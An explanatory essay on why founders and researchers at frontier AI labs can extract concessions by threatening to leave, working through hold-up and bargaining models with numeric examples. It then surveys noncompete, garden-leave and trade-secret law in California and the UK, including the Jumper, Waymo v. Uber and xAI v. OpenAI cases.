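# Founder exit threats and lab spinoffs in frontier AI, and what they do to competition and safety commitments

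## Why people who can leave have bargaining power

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They spend enormous sums on computing hardware, but a small number of founders, executives and researchers hold much of the knowledge that makes the hardware valuable. These people can resign, and some of them can also raise money and found a new lab, called a spinoff, even if the old lab objects. They make an exit threat when they say or hint that they will leave unless the lab meets a demand about pay, control or policy.

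People have been leaving frontier AI labs, or threatening to, for nearly as long as the labs have existed. OpenAI's founders bargained by email in 2017 over who would control the organisation, former OpenAI staff went on to found Anthropic, and by 2026 spinoffs were billion-dollar companies. A departure can affect competition, since it may create a new competitor or slow down the lab left behind. It can also affect safety commitments, a lab's stated promises to test, delay, restrict or stop under given conditions, because the people who made a promise may be gone when the lab has to keep it. The effect of a threat to leave depends on the bargaining power behind it. The economics of that bargaining power predates frontier AI labs and comes mostly from papers about other settings, including printing presses, fruit picking and a chef's work on a yacht.

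### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

A contract is incomplete when it cannot specify what happens in every future circumstance, so the parties have to bargain over some decisions later. Employment contracts at AI labs are incomplete because a lab hiring a researcher in 2020 could not have specified which models that person would be training in 2026, or what the lab should do if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

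This does no harm as long as both sides can easily go elsewhere, but it becomes a problem once one of them has spent money on something that is worth much less outside the relationship. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for publisher B, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next best customer, publisher C, would pay only $3,500. B can now say business is bad and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner has no better offer. The $2,000 difference is the "appropriable quasi-rent". The owner would never have bought the press without this income, but B can stop paying it and still use the press.

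Taking that money is hold-up, which means using another party's sunk, relationship-specific investment to extract better terms. The owner of the press can do it too, by threatening to remove the press when the publisher has no other printer available. Klein and colleagues point out that this threat gives the owner leverage even if removing the press would breach the contract and a court would forbid it, because the publisher would lose money from the first day without a press. The economist Oliver Williamson had already described the underlying danger in 1975 as "small numbers" opportunism, since only a few printers can step in after the contract is signed, even if many competed for it.

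Their second example is closer to an AI lab because the scarce input is people. A farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that will sell for $400,000. Picking should cost $45,000 and transport $5,000. At harvest the pickers, whose union can keep other pickers out, refuse to work for less than $390,000. If the farmer agrees, he is left with $5,000 after transport, but he needed $350,000 to cover his costs and earn a normal return on his capital. He has no good alternative that season because the peaches will rot. But he will not plant on those terms again, so the union can do this only once. A union that expects to come back every year therefore has a reason to keep its word. Klein and colleagues expect this, together with forfeitable bonds and outside arbitration, to preserve most such relationships. A founder who expects to make this kind of bargain only once has less to lose from a reputation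 for bargaining hard.

### What owners own

When a printing press is the source of the trouble, the publisher can buy it. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) asked what such a purchase changes, since the former owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before. They answered that it transfers residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher and a printer have agreed on a fixed number of copies of a book, it sells out, and the contract doesn't cover a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

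In the first stage of their model, two managers make investments that no contract can describe, such as the effort of building a well-run firm. In the second, they make production decisions that nobody could have specified in advance. By then the circumstances are clear, so the two renegotiate and settle on the efficient decision. If a second printing is worthwhile, it goes ahead whoever owns the press. But because the owner could have refused, the owner gets a larger share of the profit. Both managers anticipate this when deciding how much to invest. Giving one manager control strengthens that manager's reason to invest and weakens the other's, and every way of allocating control distorts somebody's effort.

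*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership of an asset as the power to exclude people from it. In the paper's example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, will pay for, and only aboard one yacht. The meals are worth 240 to the tycoon, so the training is worthwhile. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would leave him 80, less than the training costs, so he does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon. He can then expect 120, so he trains. Hart and Moore conclude that it can be efficient for an indispensable person to own the assets, even if that person makes no important investment. This argument supports founders who ask for control of a lab, provided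 they really are indispensable.

A lab's assets in this sense are its chips, its code, its name and its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The lab can lock a departing researcher out of all of them the same day, but it cannot make the researcher stay. Klein and colleagues noted that the law against slavery prevents a firm from owning an employee as it can own a printing press, and that an employee may threaten to quit after the firm has made its investment unless the firm raises the wage. *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) applies the same point to founders, who cannot bind themselves to a firm in return for investors' money. Economists call human capital inalienable for this reason. Noncompetes are contract terms that bar a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for a set time, but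 they do not make anyone stay.

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) shows how an entrepreneur's ability to quit can limit what investors expect to get back, so that some profitable projects never find funding. The entrepreneur in the model needs an investor's money and can walk away at any time, losing at most the project's physical assets. If the project earns 10 in each of two periods and the assets are worth nothing without him, he can credibly promise the investor 8 of the first period's 10, because the investor can seize that period's cash if he defaults. He can't credibly promise 8 of the second period's 10, because he can quit when that period begins. Neither side earns anything without the other, so they would renegotiate and he would get 5. The version published in 1994 puts this limit on investors' returns at the centre. The entrepreneur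 in this model has no other job to go to, so his bargaining power comes entirely from being needed.

People can be needed for their own talent, but also because others depend on working with them. Rajan and Zingales (1998) argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* that access to critical resources gives people power, as ownership does, and sometimes more effectively. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes how institutional investors, worried about the direction of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, tried to rein in its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned everything a shareholder can own, but colleagues and clients had built their work around Saatchi and were much less productive without him, which tied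 them to him more closely than any contract tied them to the agency.

Rajan and Zingales also explain why such exits became easier. A team with a good idea once depended on its employer for capital, but when outside finance is plentiful, the team can raise money and buy the same equipment itself. They cite a finding by the business scholar Amar Bhidé that 71 per cent of the companies on the Inc 500, a list of young and fast-growing firms, had founders who exploited an opportunity that arose at their previous employer. Firms can defend themselves by delaying vesting, so that employees earn their shares only by staying, or by innovating so quickly that whatever a departing group takes is out of date by the time the group is up and running. For a frontier lab, the second defence means racing its own former staff, and Rajan and Zingales thought that potential competition from insiders might put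 more pressure on a dominant firm than competition from outside. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study whether this extra speed comes at the expense of caution.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab is worth 100 with its founder and 60 without, and the founder could get 10 elsewhere. The two sides would have 70 in total if the founder left, so an agreement that keeps the founder is worth 30 to them jointly. If they split this surplus evenly, each gets 15 more than they would have had apart, so the founder ends up with 25 and the lab's other owners with 75.

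In general, if the lab is worth V with the founder and W without, and the founder's outside option (what the founder would get by leaving) is worth r, the founder receives r + (V − W − r)/2, which simplifies to (V − W + r)/2.

Now investors offer to back a spinoff that would be worth 25 to the founder. The formula gives (100 − 60 + 25)/2, or 32.5, so the founder is 7.5 better off without leaving or doing any more work. Suppose the spinoff would also hire away the lab's engineers and customers, leaving the old lab worth only 50. The founder would then get (100 − 50 + 25)/2, or 37.5. Lowering the old lab's value by one unit raises the founder's payoff as much as improving the founder's own prospects by one unit. So if two founders have identical offers from investors, the one who would take the research team along can bargain for much more than the one who would leave alone.

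The founder should not actually leave in any of these three cases, since even in the last one the two sides have a total of 75 apart and 100 together. On these numbers, leaving makes sense when the two sides would have more than 100 apart, for instance if the spinoff is worth 45 to the founder and the old lab keeps its 60. A founder who has come to dislike what the lab is doing may also value staying at much less than the lab's accounts would suggest, which lowers the 100. Some break-ups are also mistakes, since neither side can see the other's numbers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) report in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists have looked to this kind of incomplete information to explain why rational bargainers fail to agree.

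The lab can foresee the negotiation, and this changes what it is willing to build. Suppose it could spend 12 on a project that adds 20 to its value, but only if the founder stays. The project might be a large training run based on a method that only the founder understands. It would produce a net gain of 8. Once the lab has spent the money, however, it is worth 120 with the founder and still 60 without. The surplus to be split has grown from 30 to 50, so the founder's payoff rises from 25 to 35 and the lab's from 75 to 85. The lab would spend 12 to gain 10, so it turns the project down, for the same reason that the peach farmer stops planting. The project could go ahead if the founder put up at least 2 of the 12 in advance, but the lab would still have to trust the founder not to reopen the terms.

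A lab may also spend money on projects that produce nothing but strengthen its bargaining position. If it pays for understudies who could replace the founder, and this raises its value without the founder from 60 to 70, its own payoff rises from 75 to 80. The lab would therefore pay up to 5 for the understudies, even though total value with the founder on board has not changed. Klein and colleagues described the same waste in the case of the publisher, who may keep standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having. At an AI lab, the spending may be less wasteful, because sharing knowledge among several people also protects against accidents.

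### The outside-option principle

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that the even split assumes bargaining starts from what each side would get after a final break. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons why people settle: they lose something by waiting, or they fear that the talks will break down. If they settle because waiting hurts them, the right starting point is what each side gets while the dispute goes on. What they could get by leaving for good then follows the outside-option principle. An outside offer has no effect unless it beats the share a person would get by staying. If it does, the other side has to match it but need not exceed it.

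Two people divide a pie of size 1 by making offers in turn, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a factor δ slightly below 1. The first to propose keeps x. The second could refuse and become the proposer one round later, which would be worth δx today, so the first must offer her that much now. Hence 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ), and with δ close to 1 each gets about half. If the second person has a job offer worth 0.3, her share stays the same, because she gets almost 0.5 by staying and the first person knows she won't leave. A job offer worth 0.6 would raise her share to 0.6.

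Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, explains the distinction with the sale of a house. The seller can live in the house while she negotiates, so the comfort of living there is an inside option and improves her bargaining position. Another buyer's offer is an outside option, because she can accept it only by ending talks with the first buyer. The two rules can lead to very different prices. In one of his legal examples, a farmer is entitled to have a miner restore his topsoil, which is worth $8,000 to the farmer and would cost the miner $30,000. The miner pays $19,000 to be released from this duty if they split the difference, but $8,000 under the outside-option principle.

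Experimental evidence supports the principle. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), London School of Economics students who had not studied bargaining theory negotiated while holding outside options. According to Wickelgren, the principle predicted their deals much better than splitting the difference did.

The founder's share therefore depends on what happens during the dispute. Suppose first that the lab carries on without the founder's help, at a rate equivalent to its value of 60, while the founder lives on the equivalent of 10. Splitting the remaining 30 evenly again gives the founder 25. The spinoff worth 25 adds nothing here, because the founder gets that much anyway. An offer worth 30 would raise the founder's share only to 30, whereas the even split from exit values would have given 35. The damage the spinoff could do to the lab also has no effect,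 because the lab prefers its 75 to any outcome in which the founder leaves.

Suppose instead that all work stops until the two agree, so neither gets anything in the meantime. An even split of the 100 would give each 50, but the lab could get 60 by letting the founder go, so it gets 60 and the founder gets 40. If investors raise the founder's alternative from 10 to 25, the split doesn't change, because the founder already gets 40. But if a departure would leave the lab with only 50, the lab's alternative is no better than an even split, and the founder gets 50.

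| Founder's alternative | Even split, measured from exit | Principle applies, lab carries on during dispute | Principle applies, work stops during dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job worth 10 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Spinoff worth 25 | 32.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Spinoff worth 25 that cuts the old lab to 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 50 |

Which column fits a real lab depends on the dispute. Talks can collapse without either side choosing to end them, because investors' offers expire, news leaks or people lose their tempers. The 1989 survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein shows that when this risk outweighs the losses from delay, the floor is again what each side gets after a breakdown, and the first column becomes the better guide. A slow disagreement in which everyone keeps coming to work is closer to the second column, and a walkout that halts the lab belongs in the third.

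Theorists also disagree about how firmly the principle holds. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two possible buyers, who value the good at h and at a lower amount, l. The principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. Abreu and Manea find that strategically consistent play allows any price from h/2 to h, and that the principle's prediction follows only under further assumptions about behaviour. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a situation closer to a founder's, in which a worker reopens pay talks after receiving a better offer. If both sides are patient, any wage between the outside offer and the whole net surplus is possible, and the worker sometimes leaves. An outside offer may well bring more than a match, but these models don't predict how much more.

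The lab under-invests in both cases. If it carries on during the dispute, the project that costs 12 still returns 10. If all work stops and the founder's alternative is the job worth 10, the project returns nothing, because half of 120 is 60, which the lab could have had anyway.

### When the price is a policy

So far the founder has been paid in money, but a founder might also stay in return for a later release date, a larger share of the lab's computing power for a favoured team, or a lower safety threshold, which is the level of dangerous capability at which the lab promises to add safeguards or stop. Suppose the founder in the first case above wants a release delayed. The delay is worth 12 to the founder and loses the lab 8, so granting it adds 4 to their combined value. If they split that gain evenly, the founder gets the delay and 15 in money, worth 27 in all, and the lab keeps 77.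 Both do better than under the money-only deal, which gave them 25 and 75. If the delay lost the lab 20 instead, the lab would do better to refuse it and offer money.

A founder can use this leverage to push for either more caution or less. One who thinks the lab is too slow can use it to bring a release forward or to move computing power away from safety research, and the lab will agree on the same terms as it would to a demand for more caution.

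A lab can pay a founder a bonus today, but it has to keep a safety commitment, such as a promise about future releases, again and again, in circumstances that no one foresaw when making it. The promise is an incomplete contract, and whoever holds the residual control rights will interpret it. If the founder has lost leverage by then, because others have learned the work or investors have lost interest, the lab may reinterpret the promise or drop it. Rajan and Zingales describe power inside a firm as a "credible currency" for rewarding people who give something up now in return for compensation later. A founder who gives up a spinoff in exchange for a say over releases would therefore be wise to ask for board seats and votes.

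### Exit, voice and loyalty

The bargaining models largely leave out people who simply argue. The economist Albert Hirschman included them in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which dealt with what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. A summary from Tufts University, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, defines exit as leaving, and voice as saying what should change and trying to persuade the other members or the leaders. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled assuming that people generally give up nothing by leaving, except where loyalty is present, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money.

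The book grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which performed badly without provoking calls for reform. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the angriest freight customers had switched to private lorries and no longer complained to the railways. Easy exit weakens voice in this way, but managers can also ignore voice if there is no possibility of exit, however remote. A person who threatens to leave uses both at once, still arguing while giving managers a reason to listen.

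According to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Psych Safety's summary of Hirschman's account, the people who care most about quality are both the most effective critics and the most likely to leave first. If the same is true of caution, a lab with a more careful competitor will tend to lose the people who would have objected from inside, and the competitor's existence may make the lab less careful. It could also make the lab more careful, because a lab that fears losing these people has a reason to listen to them. Within limits, loyalty delays exit and prompts people to speak up first. Unvested shares also delay exit, but they don't encourage speaking up, and an employee with a fortune at stake may prefer to say nothing.

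### Three tests for a case

Three questions follow from the theory, and they can be put to any dispute in which someone threatened to leave a lab.

- Was the threat credible? Binmore and colleagues count a threat as bombast unless carrying it out would serve the person who makes it. Committed funding, colleagues who have said they will follow and the absence of legal obstacles all point towards credibility. So does a strong conviction that the lab is doing wrong, because a person who holds it may prefer to leave even at a large financial loss.
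- What did the person demand? Money, control and policy have different afterlives. A pay rise is over once the lab has paid it, whereas a board seat continues to shape decisions that nobody had thought of at the time. With a demand about policy, it also matters whether the person wanted more caution or less, and whether the lab would have moved that way regardless.
- Who bore the cost? When the founder's share rises from 25 to 37.5, other owners pay for it and society as a whole is neither richer nor poorer. When the lab drops a good project for fear of hold-up, the 8 it would have added is lost to everyone. Neither figure includes people outside the negotiation, such as the users of a model that a lab releases too early, and the two sides at the table have no reason of their own to count them.

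## What the law lets a departing researcher do

A researcher's threat to leave carries little weight if the law would stop them from working elsewhere, and that depends largely on where they work. Most frontier labs hire in the San Francisco Bay Area or in London, where Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, is based. An OpenAI researcher in California can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, but a senior researcher in London may have to wait a year. In both places, departing researchers cannot legally take their old lab's secrets with them. In California, trade-secret law is nearly the only legal recourse a lab has against someone who leaves to compete with it.

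### California

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful trade or profession, with a few exceptions. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen, a 2008 case about a tax accountant, the California Supreme Court rejected employers' argument that narrow restraints should survive, such as those covering only a handful of clients. Legislators added that ruling to the statute, effective January 2024.

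The exception that matters most to founders covers the sale of a business. People who sell their company can make a binding promise to the buyer not to compete with it, so a founder who has sold a company may be less free to compete than an employee who has only earned a salary.

The California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023), a second law in force since January 2024, makes a void noncompete unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees.

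Courts outside California don't have to accept this. *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* (Fisher Phillips, 2025) describes how a federal appeals court upheld an injunction under Massachusetts law against Hermalyn, an executive who left the betting company DraftKings in Massachusetts for a competitor in California. Federal courts in California also declined to apply the new law to employees based in Tennessee and Nevada, although one judge hinted that the Nevada employee might have done better against a Californian employer. By January 2025, no California appeals court had interpreted the law. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could try to rely on it, since Google is a Californian company, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

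Another California law stops employers from making staff in the state argue their disputes under another state's law. Its main loophole, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), is that it does not protect employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the contract. The researchers a lab most wants to keep are probably the most likely to have hired a lawyer.

Employees in California owe their employer loyalty until they resign. They may plan their departure, but they risk a lawsuit if they work for a competitor while on the lab's payroll. The corporate opportunity doctrine also bars directors and officers from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. A contract can make leaving expensive without forbidding it, as OpenAI's did until 2024 by putting departing employees' equity at risk.

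### London

An English court will also refuse to enforce a noncompete unless it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A court might accept a long restriction on a senior researcher who knows a lab's unreleased methods. Few people find out how a court would rule. The losing side normally pays the legal costs, and Forsters' *Potential reforms to non-compete clauses in employment contracts* notes that this may deter employees from contesting even clauses that are probably unenforceable.

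Garden leave has much the same effect before the job has ended. After an employee gives notice, the employer keeps paying the salary but tells the person to stay at home. Because the contract is still in force, the employee still owes loyalty and cannot start work elsewhere. English courts can enforce this with an injunction if the contract provides for it and the period is reasonable. They won't order the employee to return to work, so the injunction only keeps the person's skills from a competitor.

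A lab in California can offer to pay a departing researcher to stay at home, but most employees there can resign at any time and take another job the same day.

### John Jumper's year

John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said he had a year of garden leave. His contract is not public, so it isn't clear whether the whole year is paid notice or part of it is a noncompete. If the year began with the announcement, he can start at Anthropic in June 2027.

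His case does not seem to be isolated. Business Insider had reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to noncompetes that commonly lasted six months for people working on its Gemini models and up to a year for more senior researchers.

A year is a long time at the pace labs now release models. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) compared how quickly Google and Anthropic were releasing models when Jumper left. Google was heading for a gap of about four months between Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, and Gemini 3.5 Pro. In the same period, Anthropic released two significant updates to its Claude Opus models and introduced a new class of models, Mythos. At those rates, Google would release three frontier models in a year and Anthropic would update Opus six times.

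Researchers on garden leave lose mainly by falling behind on which training methods work, which experiments failed and what the next model will need. They can read published papers, but papers leave out much of this. Jumper may lose less than most, because his expertise in applying AI to biology should last longer than a specialist's knowledge of how to tune the latest chatbot. Researchers can also lose money from the delay, even while they are still being paid. Kahn wrote that investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public within months, and a researcher who receives a share grant only on the first day at work could miss a large rise in value.

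Garden leave keeps Jumper from joining Anthropic for a year, and by the time he arrives, whatever he knows about Google's plans will be old. Kahn connects the hire to Anthropic's ambitions in biology, but a well-funded lab can hire other people for that work in the meantime. Google, meanwhile, has already lost the work of a Nobel laureate it is still paying. The leave also did little to reassure Google's investors, since its shares closed 5 per cent lower on the first trading day after the two departures, though nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Jumper.

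Having to wait also weakens a founder's threat to leave. In the earlier example, the lab was worth 100 with its founder and 50 without, and the founder could start a spinoff worth 25. If the two sides split the gain from staying together evenly, the founder could bargain for 37.5. Suppose a compulsory year out cuts the spinoff's value to 15 and gives the old lab time to hold its team together, so it is worth 60 without the founder. The founder's share falls to (100 − 60 + 15)/2, or 27.5. If the lab has to pay the founder a salary of 2 over the year, the founder's alternative rises to 17 and the lab's falls to 58, so the founder's share rises to 29.5. An unpaid noncompete therefore reduces the founder's bargaining power more than paid garden leave of the same length. Under the outside-option principle, the wait makes no difference if the lab carries on as normal during the dispute, because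 the founder gets 25 either way.

### Two attempts at reform

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, voted 3–2 to ban almost all noncompetes, which would have brought the rest of the country closer to California. The FTC estimated that noncompetes bound about 30 million workers at the time. The rule would have let existing agreements with senior executives stand but barred new ones. In August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide in Ryan LLC v. FTC, holding that the agency had no power to make it. The FTC appealed, but under new leadership it dropped the appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge individual noncompetes instead. State law therefore still governs noncompetes for most workers. The rule would have changed little for labs in California, and it would not have covered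 DeepMind's staff in London.

For a decade, Britain has been considering whether to restrict noncompete clauses. The Conservative government first explored restrictions in 2016 and announced a three-month cap in May 2023, but it lost office in July 2024 without enacting one, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The Labour government's working paper of November 2025 includes options for a complete ban and a limit on length, perhaps three months, with a longer limit for smaller companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper Options to Reform Noncompete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2025). The government also asked about banning noncompetes only below a certain salary, with a suggested threshold of £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete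 clauses* (2025).

The consultation closed on 18 February 2026. A week later Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), backed combining the two ideas, with a ban below a salary threshold and a limit on length above it. The proposals had not yet become law, so the old rules still applied.

A salary threshold would do little for senior AI researchers, most of whom earn far more than £125,140. A three-month limit would help them more, but only if it also covered garden leave. The 2023 plan expressly excluded garden leave and paid notice. If a new law did the same, a lab could replace a one-year noncompete with a one-year notice period and keep a researcher out of the market for just as long, although it would have to pay the researcher during that year. The working paper does not propose compulsory pay during a noncompete, which France, Germany and Italy already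 require, according to Freshfields' *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts*.

### What happens when people can leave freely

California's legislators declared in the 2023 law that empirical research shows noncompetes hold back innovation and growth, but cited no studies. The best-known research supports part of that claim.

In his classic 1999 paper, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that noncompete law helped Silicon Valley pull ahead of Route 128, the technology district around Boston that had been a serious rival until the 1980s. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's success to a culture in which engineers moved freely between firms and took ideas with them, but Gilson thought the law came first. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, because of a rule it had adopted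 in the 1870s for reasons unrelated to technology. California firms all gained from being able to hire each other's engineers, even though each would have liked to keep its own. The account is persuasive, but it compares only two places, which differed in many other ways, and Gilson did not test it statistically.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used a monthly US government survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. The monthly rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states, a gap of roughly 40 per cent of the sample's average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the cause is state law rather than something peculiar to the Valley. But Californians in other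 industries, covered by the same law, changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the freedom to leave seems to matter most where many firms want the same skills.

Michigan provided a cleaner test when it repealed its 1905 ban on noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a reform of competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare the change in how often Michigan inventors switched employers with the change in other states that still did not enforce noncompetes. They also adjusted for the troubles of the car industry. Relative to inventors in the other states, those in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers. The drop was largest among inventors with firm-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields.

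In *Screening Spinouts?* (2018), Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara studied 5.5 million new companies and found that fewer people founded companies in their former employer's industry where states enforced noncompetes more strictly. Compared with founders who had moved into a different industry, those who still did so had earned more in their previous jobs, and their companies started larger, stayed larger and were more likely to survive their first years. The researchers attribute this to the threat of a lawsuit deterring weaker founders. The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in the Michigan result, because states with strict enforcement also differ in other ways.

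Part of this probably applies to AI labs. The Michigan inventors who lost the most mobility resemble frontier researchers, whose skills are rare and often tied to one lab's systems. Freedom to leave also helps explain why so many AI spinoffs start in California.

The argument that noncompetes lead to fewer but better spinoffs is weaker in AI. An ordinary founder can start small and may fail without many people noticing, so the risk of being sued can help filter out weaker founders. A new frontier lab needs enormous sums for computing power before it has a product, so investors have already turned most founders away. A noncompete might then mostly stop people whom investors consider good enough. It could also stop the wrong people, since a founder with rich backers can afford a lawsuit more easily than a safety researcher who wants to start a small testing organisation.

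The studies also deal with large groups, whereas a lab's future may depend on a handful of people. Patent records would miss many AI researchers, because they show a move only if the inventor filed patents at both firms. None of the four studies measures caution. Marx and colleagues counted moves, and Starr and colleagues looked at the size and survival of firms, but a lab can grow quickly, survive for years and still release dangerous models. In most industries, the economy benefits when ideas spread as people change jobs. The benefit is less obvious when the idea is a way of making a model more dangerous, or when it reaches a lab with weaker safeguards.

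### Trade secrets

Labs in California cannot stop people from leaving, so they sue over what people take with them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say labs file these suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protections for AI technology are weak.

A company that sues under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must first show that it had a secret. The information must be valuable because competitors do not know it and could not easily discover it by proper means, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict because the jury was told that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully. The decision makes it harder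 for companies to sue in California and the other western states the court covers.

The company must then show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. Model weights and source code are fairly easy to identify as secrets, and copying them leaves traces. A researcher's memory of which experiments failed is harder to identify and trace. In some states a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California's courts reject this argument because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete, as Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The federal act also bars courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what the person knows.

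Waymo v. Uber shows how much a strong case can be worth. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded more than 14,000 files shortly before he resigned in January 2016. He founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber agreed to buy that August. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber in 2017. Investigators Uber hired before the purchase had found that Levandowski still had Google files, and Uber had agreed to protect him against some claims by his former employer. Judge William Alsup concluded that Uber probably knew, or should have known, that he had the files, and barred him from working on the key sensor technology. Uber fired him. In February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced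 to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The settlement left no ruling that binds other courts, but the case showed companies the risk of buying a team without checking what its members had brought with them.

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a weaker case against OpenAI. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. In August it sued one of them, Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok 4 model, for theft of trade secrets and breach of his confidentiality agreement, among other claims listed in xAI's *Complaint* (2025). It alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Li denies wrongdoing. In September it sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of encouraging the thefts. In OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses*, the company's lawyers replied that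 xAI's staff had used their statutory right to leave, and blamed Musk's management style and punishing work schedules.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026, saying that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She had considered xAI's best evidence in tentative views issued in January (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She described an OpenAI recruiter who exchanged encrypted messages with Li and replied "nw!" to an unknown statement of his at around the time of one of the downloads, but she did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged him to steal anything.

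xAI tried again, this time concentrating on a presentation that Li gave during his job interviews. Lin dismissed that version too on 15 June 2026, and did not allow xAI another attempt. Her reasons, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, are worth following closely because job interviews like Li's are common at AI labs.

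xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking him to present a past project, knowing that he worked on reinforcement learning, a training method in which OpenAI was allegedly behind. Lin answered that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring. If that were enough, any employer could be liable for holding an interview.

xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have realised they were hearing secrets. Li's slides described training recipes, which of them had worked best and what had gone wrong, and the first page bore the words "confidential material". But xAI did not allege that Li had actually shown the slides, and it did not give the court a copy. Even if the interviewers saw the label, Lin wrote, they could have taken it to refer to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's hiring process confidential. They might also have thought the material was sensitive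 without knowing that it was a trade secret. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which the defendant allegedly received a technical report marked with the owner's name and the words "Internal Only".

Lin added that xAI would have lost on this theory even if OpenAI had known. Acquiring a secret under the federal act requires active conduct, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received whatever Li disclosed. A lab still risks liability if it asks a rival's employee for secrets or uses them, but it is hard to sue if its interviewers ask general questions and listen, even if a candidate reveals a secret.

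The ruling did not settle whether Li took anything. *No plausible claim* (Briegleb, 2026) reports that Lin wrote in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, and the separate case against Li was still going when she dismissed this one. Tishler recounts that xAI obtained an emergency order keeping Li out of OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and that OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The withdrawal also damaged xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li never started work there and so could hardly have used xAI's code on its behalf.

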